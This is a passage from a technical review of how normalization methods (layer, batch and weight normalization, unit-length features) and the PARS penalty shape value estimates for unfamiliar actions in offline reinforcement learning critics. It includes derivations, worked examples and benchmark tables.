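Ziomek and colleagues derived a limit that does not involve w by working out where training ends. Their Theorem 3.2 covers infinitely wide, fully connected networks with ReLU or a similar activation and at least one layer normalization anywhere. It shows that there is a constant C such that the tangent kernel satisfies K(x,x) ≤ C for every input x. In the proof, K(x,x) is a ratio of two functions of the input's length, and it levels off because both functions grow at the same rate.

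Theorem 3.3 turns this into a limit on the predictions after training on fixed targets. The printed limit is √(C × max|y| / λ_min) × |D|, where |D| is the number of training examples, max|y| is the size of the largest target, and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of K(X,X), which must be positive. This limit scales wrongly with the targets, because doubling every target doubles every prediction but raises the limit by only 41%. With large enough targets, the limit would fall below the targets, which the trained network reproduces exactly.

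The correct limit follows from the kernel formula. The kernel is a dot product of gradients, so the gradient at x has length √K(x,x), which is at most √C. The prediction at x is the dot product of that gradient with the total parameter change c, whose squared length is y · K(X,X)^-1 y. This is at most |y|² / λ_min, and |y|² is at most |D| × max|y|². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

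|E[f(x)]| ≤ √(C × |D| / λ_min) × max|y|,

where E averages over the random initial weights.

The limit is loose when training inputs resemble each other. Suppose C is 1 and two recorded pairs have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.98 with each other. The smallest eigenvalue is then 0.02, and with a largest target of 10 the limit is 100. If the targets are 10 and 9, the actual length of c is only 10.8, so no prediction can exceed 10.8. If the targets are 10 and 0, the length is about 50, because separating two such similar inputs requires a large parameter change. Nearly parallel features at consecutive states should therefore weaken this guarantee, but only slightly unless their targets differ substantially.

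Architecture alone would not give such a limit. Proposition 3.4 states that, for some networks with layer normalization, the parameter settings that fit the data best include some with arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere. A hidden unit that is off on all the data, like relu(x − 1) in the earlier example, shows how this can happen, because its output weight could be 1 or 1 million without affecting the training loss. Gradient descent does not change that weight, and Theorem 3.3 relies on this kind of behavior. The limit √n × |w| still holds, but an output weight of 1 million makes it too large to be useful.

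### Bounded features can still run away

Theorem 3.3 assumes fixed targets, but TD targets contain the network's own estimates. This difference matters in a small example where two recorded pairs, with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), both lead to the same unvisited pair, with features (0.71, 0.71). All three vectors have length 1. If both recorded pairs have a target of 10, training sets w to (10, 10), which gives the unvisited pair a value of 14.1. This is 41% more than any value in the data and exactly the corrected theorem's limit for two perpendicular gradients of length 1.

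Now suppose every step gives a reward of 1 and gamma is 0.9, so all true values are 10. The targets for the recorded pairs start at 1. If training fits each frozen target completely, the next targets are 1 + 0.9 × 1.41 = 2.27, then 3.89, 5.96, 8.58 and 11.9. They pass the true value and keep growing by more than 27% at every refresh.

With only one recorded step, features of length 1 would have prevented this divergence, because their dot product can't exceed 1 and gamma makes the target's response even smaller. With two recorded steps, both updates raise the value of the unvisited pair, which grows faster than the values at the recorded steps. The example shows that limiting the feature norm doesn't guarantee convergence, but it keeps the features fixed, so it doesn't show that normalized networks often diverge.

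The argument for layer normalization in TD learning is therefore partly about the kernel. Yue and colleagues say layer normalization works because it makes an update affect distant pairs less, which should keep the eigenvalues of A low. They also report that it stops Q-learning from diverging on Baird's counterexample, a small classic problem on which linear Q-learning diverges.

### What happens past the edge of the data

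In the toy fits of Ziomek and colleagues, which use fixed targets, networks with layer normalization levelled off soon after the last data point on the sine, the straight line and the parabola. Placing the normalization before every hidden layer, only the first or only the last made little difference. On the straight line, the plain network extrapolated correctly and the normalized networks did not. Ball and colleagues fitted a target equal to the distance from the centre of a circle of radius 0.5. Layer normalization kept the predictions bounded, but the target keeps growing, so the predictions must be too low far enough from the centre.

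Networks whose outputs level off predicted better on two real datasets. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms to predict a structural measure, then tested them on larger proteins. Networks with layer normalization explained 50% of the variation among the larger proteins, compared with 31% for the plain network and 27% for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. All of them explained about 60% on proteins in the training size range. The plain network's errors also rose fastest with size. Layer normalization also improved predictions of age from photographs of people from ethnic groups missing from the training data.

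Ziomek and colleagues note that a bounded prediction need not be correct. Even with normalization, half of the variation among the larger proteins remained unexplained.

### Layer normalization in trained critics

Ball and colleagues wanted an agent that learns from older recordings while also collecting its own data. Keeping the policy close to the recordings would have limited its exploration, but layer normalization limits the values without restricting the actions. In 2023 they tested layer normalization on three tasks for a robot hand: spinning a pen, opening a door and moving a ball. Removing it lowered the average score and made runs less consistent. When they cut the recordings from 500 to the 22 from human experts, the agent without normalization made no progress on any task, while the agent with it still beat earlier methods.

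In the same year, Yue and colleagues added layer normalization to the offline method Diff-QL, whose scores had collapsed on most AntMaze tasks. The scores below are averages over the last ten training checkpoints.

| Maze and dataset | Diff-QL | With layer normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Small, diverse | 69.5 | 88.5 |
| Medium, play | 0.0 | 85.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 6.4 | 83.9 |
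| Large, play | 1.6 | 65.4 |
| Large, diverse | 4.4 | 67.1 |
| Average | 29.6 | 80.8 |

The best competing method averaged 77.2. Normalization also made a weaker policy constraint usable. On the large "play" maze, scores stayed steady under the weak constraint that had let the values diverge before normalization.

Normalization also raised scores substantially on sparse data, but they stayed far below those of good methods trained on the full data. With 1% of the transitions from nine locomotion datasets, it raised CQL's total score from about 50 to 300 points, and that of TD3+BC, which adds imitation to TD3, from 70 to 228. Good methods trained on the full data total more than 810, so preventing divergence did not make up for the missing transitions. On the full datasets, normalization made little difference.

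The result was similar for agents that collect their own data. Without a slow target network, SAC's return stayed near zero on two walking-robot tasks. With layer normalization added, it did as well as standard SAC, which uses a slow target. Normalization thus replaced the delay that usually keeps bootstrapping stable, at least on these two tasks.

In 2026, Bu and colleagues trained 32 pairs of agents on Walker2d with wide critics and four updates per step of experience. The two agents in each pair had the same random seed, but only one had layer normalization. Within 80,000 steps, 17 of the plain critics diverged and none of the normalized ones did. Yet the normalized agents ended with a lower median score, so the absence of divergence doesn't prove that a critic is better. We can't tell from the scores whether the normalized agents' values were too low, their learning was slower or something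 else was wrong.

The benefit seems to come from normalizing the critic. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tests agents that learn small corrections to an existing policy. Performance collapsed on both tasks when the critic had no normalization, and normalizing the actor instead did not help. According to the paper, without normalization the critic's much larger inputs mask the effect of such small corrections.

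### Weight decay, dropout and batch normalization

Methods that don't fix the length of each feature vector have done less well. Yue and colleagues compared several in 2023 on a Walker2d dataset, without a slow target network. Weight decay and dropout left the largest eigenvalue and the divergence about as bad as in the plain critic. Weight normalization, which controls the length of the weight vectors, reduced both. Only layer normalization gave a low eigenvalue and steady values without forcing the policy towards the recorded actions.

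Hussing and colleagues suggest that weight decay falls short because it pulls weights down throughout the network, even where fitting the data requires high values. It also needs a coefficient that suits each task. Ball and colleagues found that weight decay performed worse than an ensemble of critics on every group of tasks they tried, and that dropout performed poorly on tasks with rare rewards.

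Batch normalization rescales each unit across a batch of inputs, whereas layer normalization rescales each input across the units. Suppose a unit's outputs have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 over past batches. If an unfamiliar input produces an output of 102, the normalized output is 100, so batch normalization with these statistics does not limit the feature norm at unfamiliar inputs. If the mean and standard deviation are instead computed from a batch that includes the input, the input inflates the standard deviation, and its normalized output can't exceed about 16 in a batch of 256.

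In the comparison by Yue and colleagues, batch normalization kept the eigenvalue low at first, but it later rose and the values oscillated. They suspected this happened because the estimates and targets shared statistics even though their actions came from different sources. Later work supports this suspicion and offers a remedy. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (Palenicek, Vogt and Peters, 2025) builds on CrossQ, a 2024 algorithm that passes the recorded pairs and the next pairs through the critic as one batch, so that the statistics cover both the recorded actions and the ones the policy chooses.

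The same problem arises when the critic evaluates the actor's own actions. In *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025), using stored statistics at that step gave stable learning and beat the baseline. Using the current batch's statistics made performance much worse, and larger batches did not fix this. The 2023 result is therefore evidence against only one way of using batch normalization.

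### Features of length one

Hussing and colleagues chose a stricter constraint than layer normalization. They divide each feature vector by its own length, so it always has length 1 and

|Q(s,a)| ≤ |w|.

Ball and colleagues published this limit, and it is correct in this case. Earlier layers can no longer raise a value by lengthening the features, so the scale of the critic's values has to come from the last layer. A value of 50 requires output weights of length 50 or more. Measurements in 2024 confirmed the shift. After 100,000 updates on 1,000 samples, most of the weight norm was in the last layer, and the earlier layers had smaller weights than those in the plain critic.

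In that test, the plain critic's values had diverged. With unit-length features, the values stayed at about a tenth of the total reward per episode, which is roughly what a discount factor of 0.99 and episodes of 1,000 steps should give. The agent started learning as soon as new data arrived. Comparing the size of the values with what the task allows gives better evidence than a score alone. However, the values were for recorded pairs, so the test doesn't measure the error at unvisited ones.

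On 15 standard control tasks, the normalized agent with eight updates per step matched the average score of an agent that used 32 updates and periodically reset its networks. On robot dogs, an agent that relied on resets alone did no better than random behaviour, while one with unit-length features performed well with a single update per step.

The normalized agent performed slightly worse with 32 updates than with eight. Resetting only its actor recovered much of the lost performance, so value divergence wasn't the only problem. On a one-legged hopping task, the normalized agent stopped improving with two critics, but with one critic it overtook the agent with resets. Hussing and colleagues believe that taking the lower of the two critics' estimates made the agent too pessimistic once normalization had removed the divergence. On some other tasks, learning with a single critic was unstable.

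### Fixing the weights as well

Normalizing the features doesn't stop the weights from growing, and this growth slows learning in the normalized layers. Palenicek and colleagues found that CrossQ's weight norms grew much faster with five updates per step than with one. They rescaled the weights of the first two layers to length 1 after every update and applied only weight decay to the last layer. With these changes, five updates per step worked reliably better than one or two across 15 simulated control tasks. Removing the weight normalization hurt performance more than any other change they tried, and without it the agent often learned nothing useful on tasks with simulated muscles.

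This improvement need not come from more accurate values. Palenicek and colleagues also compared the original CrossQ's value estimates with the returns its policy then collected. On a task where a dog robot must stand, the errors varied little even though the agent did not learn reliably. They concluded that value errors did not cause the instability, so they turned to the weight norms.

SimbaV2, the critic from Lee and colleagues, scales both the features and most of the weights to length 1. Scaling the raw observation in the same way would make (1, 0) and (2, 0) identical, so SimbaV2 first appends a constant of 3. After scaling, the two become (0.32, 0, 0.95) and (0.55, 0, 0.83). At large distances the difference nearly disappears, because (100, 0) and (200, 0) both end up very close to (1, 0, 0). The network's output can therefore differ between moderate distances but levels off at large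 ones. Without the appended constant, the average score over 57 tasks fell from 0.892 to 0.810.

SimbaV2 also limits the value in a way that doesn't depend on the weights. It predicts probabilities for a fixed list of possible returns and uses them to compute a weighted average of those returns, so the value can't fall outside the list's range. The method has to rescale the rewards so that this range covers the true returns. Replacing this output with an ordinary one trained with squared error lowered the average score to 0.846.

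Training the network to predict probabilities over a fixed list of returns also limits the size of the updates. *XQC* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the network's outputs has a length of at most √2. Under squared error, that gradient is as large as the TD error, so a single false target of 1,000 can cause a huge update. XQC combines the cross-entropy loss with batch normalization and unit-length weights. It matched SimbaV2 over 55 tasks with about 4.5 times fewer parameters.

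When Palenicek and colleagues replaced XQC's batch normalization with layer normalization, the score fell more than when they removed either of the other two components. They attribute this to the shape of the loss. On a task where a robot dog must trot, critics with batch normalization had condition numbers at least ten times lower. The condition number is the ratio of the steepest to the gentlest curvature, and gradient descent is slow when it is high. Batch normalization may therefore be better for fast learning, even though it does not limit the error at a single unfamiliar input.

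*FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of constraint. Its critic has batch normalization inside its layers and unit-length weights. Just before the output, it divides each feature vector by its root mean square, which fixes the vector's length at √n for n features. This last step is meant specifically to stop out-of-distribution inputs from producing unbounded features. The agent outperformed strong alternatives across more than 60 robot tasks, but it also used larger networks, more data and far fewer updates, so the scores don't show how much the step contributed.

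### Under the limit but above the data

A normalized critic can overestimate the value of an unvisited pair while staying far below its limit. In the critic with 256 units and output weights of length 10, the ReLU typically removes about half of the squared length, leaving feature vectors of length about 11.3. A recorded pair with an estimate of 10 then has a cosine of about 0.09 with w. If an unvisited pair has features of the same length but a cosine of 0.2, its estimate is 22.6, which is more than twice the recorded pair's estimate but far below the limit of 160.

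A critic limited to a fixed list of returns can make the same error. If the list runs from 0 to 100 and every recorded pair is worth 10, the critic can still rate an unvisited pair at 100. Such limits can't rule out overestimation, because they must allow the highest value in the data, and most pairs are worth less than that.

Training also keeps moving the policy toward actions the critic overrates, and in the action-length measurements described earlier, layer normalization barely changed which actions the critic rated highest. In the pushing robot example, the best recorded action was worth 3, and a straight continuation rated the maximum force at 9 when its true value was 0. If a normalized critic leveled off at 4, the error would fall from 9 to 4, but the robot would still push with maximum force because 4 is more than any recorded action is worth.

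## Can a value network be made to rate unfamiliar actions lower?

In the pushing example, a limit on the critic's values left the maximum force rated above every recorded push. To make the robot prefer pushes it has data on, the estimates must stop rising, or start falling, where the data end. Many offline methods instead restrict which actions can be chosen, without changing the slope. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lets the TD target use only actions close to a recorded one. If the recorded pushes stop at a force of 0.5 and the network continues with a slope of 4, its estimate at 0.6 is 3.4, while the true value is 3.36. The network still rates the maximum force at 9, when its true value is 0, but the target never uses that estimate.

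In *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), Kim, Shin and colleagues propose PARS, a method meant to change the slope at which the critic extrapolates. PARS multiplies all rewards by a large constant, uses layer normalization in the critic, and trains the critic to give very low values to actions that the robot can't perform.

### Larger rewards and finer features

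Positive targets raise the estimates for recorded actions. The estimates for unfamiliar actions stay near the network's initial output, which is usually close to zero, if the kernel between unfamiliar and recorded actions is small. Kim, Shin and colleagues argue that larger rewards reduce this kernel because they force the network to distinguish its inputs more finely.

The paper illustrates this with a staircase of five equal steps that approximates the line y = x between 0 and 1. If each step has the height of the line at its left edge, the largest error is 0.2. For y = 5x, the largest error is 1, and reducing it to 0.2 takes 25 steps. Five steps would still be enough if the inputs ran only from 0 to 0.2. According to the paper, layer normalization prevents the network from narrowing the range in this way, because it keeps each layer's normalized outputs on a sphere of fixed size.

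The staircase is only an analogy. A network can fit targets five times as large by multiplying its output weights by five, which leaves its features as coarse as before. Likewise, in the kernel formula for very wide networks, multiplying every target by a constant multiplies the predictions for familiar and unfamiliar actions by the same constant. Reward scaling can therefore lower unfamiliar values relative to familiar ones only if the kernel changes during training. Such a change is plausible in an ordinary network because its parameters have to move further to reach larger targets, but this explanation is an inference.

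### Fitting a cone

Kim, Shin and colleagues tested the idea on the regression task described earlier, in which the cone-shaped target is the distance from the centre and the data fill only a circle of radius 0.5. They multiplied the target by a scale between 1 and 100 and mapped the predictions over a square with coordinates from −1 to 1. Without normalization, predictions outside the circle rose far above the recorded values, and a larger scale did not help. With normalization and a scale of 1, predictions outside the circle rose less but were still higher than those inside. With normalization and a scale of 100, they were noticeably lower, and they stayed closer to zero over a wider area with coordinates up to 5.

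The kernel for a point at the edge of the data also changed: it was high outside the circle at a scale of 1 and lower there at a scale of 100. Networks with no activation function still gave high values outside the circle, even with normalization and a scale of 100. Both results fit the explanation that larger targets change the features.

Reward scaling lowered the network's predictions in this test but made them less accurate. The true cone keeps rising, so at a scale of 100 its value in the corner of the square is 141, while the highest recorded value is 50. Any prediction below 50 there is more than 90 too low.

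On AntMaze, raising the scale from 1 to 100 in a normalized critic also reduced the share of inactive units, from 91% to 58% on a small maze and from 94% to 54% on one of the largest. Scores improved too. This is weak evidence that active units lower the values of unfamiliar actions, because the larger targets could have caused both changes. In the runs by Bu and colleagues, the share of inactive units did not predict which critics would fail.

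### Penalizing impossible actions

Reward scaling can at best leave unfamiliar values near their starting point. To pull them lower, PARS adds a second term to the loss:

loss = average of (Q(s,a) − target)² + alpha × average of (Q(s,a_far) − Q_min)².

Both averages use recorded states. The action a_far is random and lies far outside the permitted range, and alpha sets the strength of the penalty. Q_min is the lowest possible value, c × r_min / (1 − gamma), where c is the reward scale, r_min is the lowest reward and gamma is the discount factor. With c = 10, r_min = −1 and gamma = 0.99, Q_min is −1,000.

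If a motor accepts commands from −1 to 1, the penalized commands have a size between 1,000 and 2,000 on AntMaze, and between 100 and 200 on the other tasks. Kim, Shin and colleagues leave this gap so that the penalty doesn't distort the values of actions the robot can perform. Scores fell when they moved the penalty close to the permitted range.

A penalty that far from the data would give a straight line only a slight downward slope. Suppose an unnormalized network's value falls in a straight line from 10 at a command of 0.5, the edge of the data, to 0 at a command of 1,000. The value drops by only about 0.01 per unit, so at the motor's limit of 1 it is still 9.995. It could also keep rising up to the limit and bend down later, in the gap where there is neither data nor a penalty.

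Layer normalization should bring the decline closer to the data, because the outputs of a normalized network change mostly at moderate distances and then level off. Suppose the value depends on the command u through u / √(u² + 1), which is 0.45 at the edge of the data (u = 0.5), 0.71 at the motor's limit (u = 1) and almost exactly 1 at u = 1,000. If the value falls linearly as this quantity rises, from 10 at the edge of the data to 0 at u = 1,000, it is 5.3 at the motor's limit. This calculation is only an illustration, but the experiments fit it. The penalty helped unnormalized critics less as the reward scale grew, and the best scores came from combining it with normalization.

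The paper's convergence proof covers an update that assigns Q_min to every input outside the convex hull of the data. PARS assigns Q_min only to the distant actions, so the proof doesn't establish how far the values fall just beyond the data.

### Scores and what they measure

PARS builds on TD3+BC, which uses an imitation term to keep the policy close to the recorded actions. For each comparison, the table shows PARS's average score and the best average among the earlier methods. The online columns show scores after 300,000 further steps of the agent's own experience. They cover fewer datasets for the robot hand and the walking robots.

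| Tasks | Best earlier method, offline | PARS, offline | Best earlier method, online | PARS, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 60.6 | 81.6 | 78.4 | 95.2 |
| Robot hand | 75.0 | 79.9 | 102.5 | 113.2 |
| Walking robots | 76.3 | 77.3 | 96.4 | 111.6 |

The offline gain is large only on AntMaze. On its two largest mazes, PARS scored 66.4 and 51.4, while the best earlier results were 22.4 and 14.2. The best method designed specifically for reaching goals scored lower than PARS on the first maze (56.6) and slightly higher on the second (54.6). Kim, Shin and colleagues tuned the settings for each dataset, but a single setting for all eight AntMaze datasets still averaged 78.2.

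The penalty's strength matters mainly at the extremes. On a medium maze, scores stayed between 91 and 92 when alpha, the penalty's weight, was between 0.001 and 0.1. They fell to 72.5 at 0.0001, where the penalty was too weak to take effect, and to 40.5 at 1, where it interfered with learning from the data. Removing the penalty when the agent began to collect its own data made learning unstable.

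A test with another method, IQL, suggests that lowering values at unfamiliar actions is only part of the explanation. IQL learns its values from recorded actions alone, so false values at unfamiliar actions never enter its targets. But reward scaling with normalization still raised its score on one of the largest mazes from 13.3 to 36.6. Adding the penalty raised it only to 37.3, as we would expect if the penalty works by lowering values that IQL never uses.

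Kim, Shin and colleagues suggest that finer features also improve the estimates at recorded actions. IQL copies recorded actions in proportion to an exponential of their advantage (how much better they are than average). Multiplying rewards by 1,000 also multiplies these advantages, so another possible reason is that the policy copies the best actions more selectively.

PARS also uses four critics on AntMaze and ten on the other tasks, and in the offline phase it trains the policy on their lowest estimate. The extra critics made little difference on AntMaze but helped elsewhere. The robot experiments don't compare the estimates at unfamiliar actions with true values, so only the toy regressions directly support the downward slope.

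### Borrowing values from nearby data

Yao and colleagues change the slope close to the data. Their method, SQOG, adds noise of at most 0.5 to each recorded action and trains the value there towards the value of the recorded action:

extra loss = beta × average of (Q(s, a + noise) − Q(s,a))².

The gradient flows only through the noisy action's value, so the term doesn't pull the recorded action's value towards it. In the pushing example, the term would flatten the slope of 4 just past the data. At a force of 1, the true value is 4, but continuing the slope gives 5 and flattening it gives 3. Flattening removes the reason to push harder, but here it also keeps the network from identifying the best action.

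Yao and colleagues checked their value estimates on a simulated cart that balances a double pendulum. For the two most frequent states in a dataset from a trained policy, they compared the estimates across the whole range of actions with the returns from simulated runs. The best action lay in a gap between recorded actions in one state and just outside their convex hull in the other. TD3+BC's estimates were wrong in both regions, while SQOG's were accurate in most cases.

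The pendulum result supports the claim that nearby data are a good guide to values in and around the hull, though it covers only two states and a one-dimensional action. In one of those states, the best action was outside the hull, which is evidence against lowering every value there. Yao and colleagues assume that the true value changes little between neighbouring actions, so their theory wouldn't cover the example of the pillar between two safe paths. They leave actions far from the hull as an open problem.

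Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Convex-Hull-Neighborhood Smooth Dual Generalization*, build on this approach but limit how much a nearby estimate can influence the target. They estimate the next state's value once from recorded actions and once from noisy versions of the policy's action, then give the second estimate a weight of lambda. If the two differ by at most e at the end of training, the learned values differ from those of a method that uses only the first by at most

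gamma × lambda × e / (1 − gamma).

With gamma at 0.9 and e at 5, this limit is 45 when lambda is 1 and 4.5 when lambda is 0.1. A smaller lambda reduces the damage from a false estimate but doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

An older method applies the same geometric idea to the policy. In 2022, Li, Zhan and colleagues trained a second network to predict how far an action lies from the recorded ones, then trained the policy to maximize value while keeping this distance below a limit. On the AntMaze data with two areas deleted, this policy still performed well, while three leading methods failed. The value estimates near the data were therefore good enough to act on. The comparison doesn't show that lowering the values of unfamiliar actions caused the other methods to fail, because only one of the three, CQL, does this.

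### When low values are wrong

Lowering the values of actions outside the data assumes that those actions are worse than the recorded ones. In the pushing example, a critic whose values decline past a force of 0.5 keeps the robot from using the maximum force, worth 0, but also the best force, worth 4. An agent that collects its own data may discover the better action later, but an offline agent cannot.

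The effect of reward scaling also depends on the sign of the values. When they are negative, an unfamiliar action whose estimated value stays near 0 is already rated above the recorded ones, and a larger scale widens the gap. Kim, Shin and colleagues therefore recommend shifting the rewards until the values are positive, which is the offset that Sun and colleagues studied. AntMaze needs no shift because its lowest possible value is 0, close to the network's initial outputs.

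The penalty also requires actions whose values can be extended beyond their allowed range, such as motor commands. It can't be used when a robot chooses between doors, because there are no out-of-range actions to penalize.

### Unvisited states

PARS applies its penalty only at recorded states. The penalty affects unvisited states indirectly, through the parameters that all states share, and it is meant to lower the estimates for extreme actions, not for every action. Suppose three actions in an unvisited state each have a true value of 5, but the network estimates them at 15, 18 and 20, with 20 for the most extreme action. If the penalty lowers the 20 to 10, the highest estimate is then 18, so a TD target that uses this state is still far too high.

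Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, tested how deliberately low values affect behaviour in new states. A simulated arm, with its shoulder at any point on a circle, had to bring its hand to the centre. The networks learned from values at four shoulder positions, 90° apart, and then controlled the arm from other positions. Weltevrede and colleagues lowered the training values by different amounts, either in the same way at all four positions or in a way that broke this symmetry. The best possible return was about 1.

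| Largest reduction | Symmetric, new positions | Asymmetric, training positions | Asymmetric, new positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The fairest comparison is at a reduction of 1, where both kinds of network performed perfectly in training but scored 0.99 and 0.68 at new positions. At a reduction of 10, the asymmetric networks failed even at the training positions, so their score of 0.23 isn't purely due to a failure to generalize.

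Weltevrede and colleagues also prove that an infinitely wide network can choose the best actions in new states no matter how low the symmetric training values are. The proof requires a large enough gap between the best action's value and the values of the others. Larger symmetric reductions probably widened this gap, which would explain why they helped.

This could matter for PARS, although Weltevrede and colleagues did not test it. PARS penalizes the same range of distant actions at every recorded state, but the values it learns should start to fall where the recorded actions end. If the data contain strong pushes to the left in one state and only weak ones in its mirror image, the critic may undervalue strong pushes only in the second state, which would be the kind of asymmetry that harmed the arm.

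The arm experiment measured returns, which depend only on how a network ranks the actions in each state, so the values at new positions may still have been far too low. The networks were also trained on fixed values, so these errors could not enter the targets, whereas in TD learning they would.
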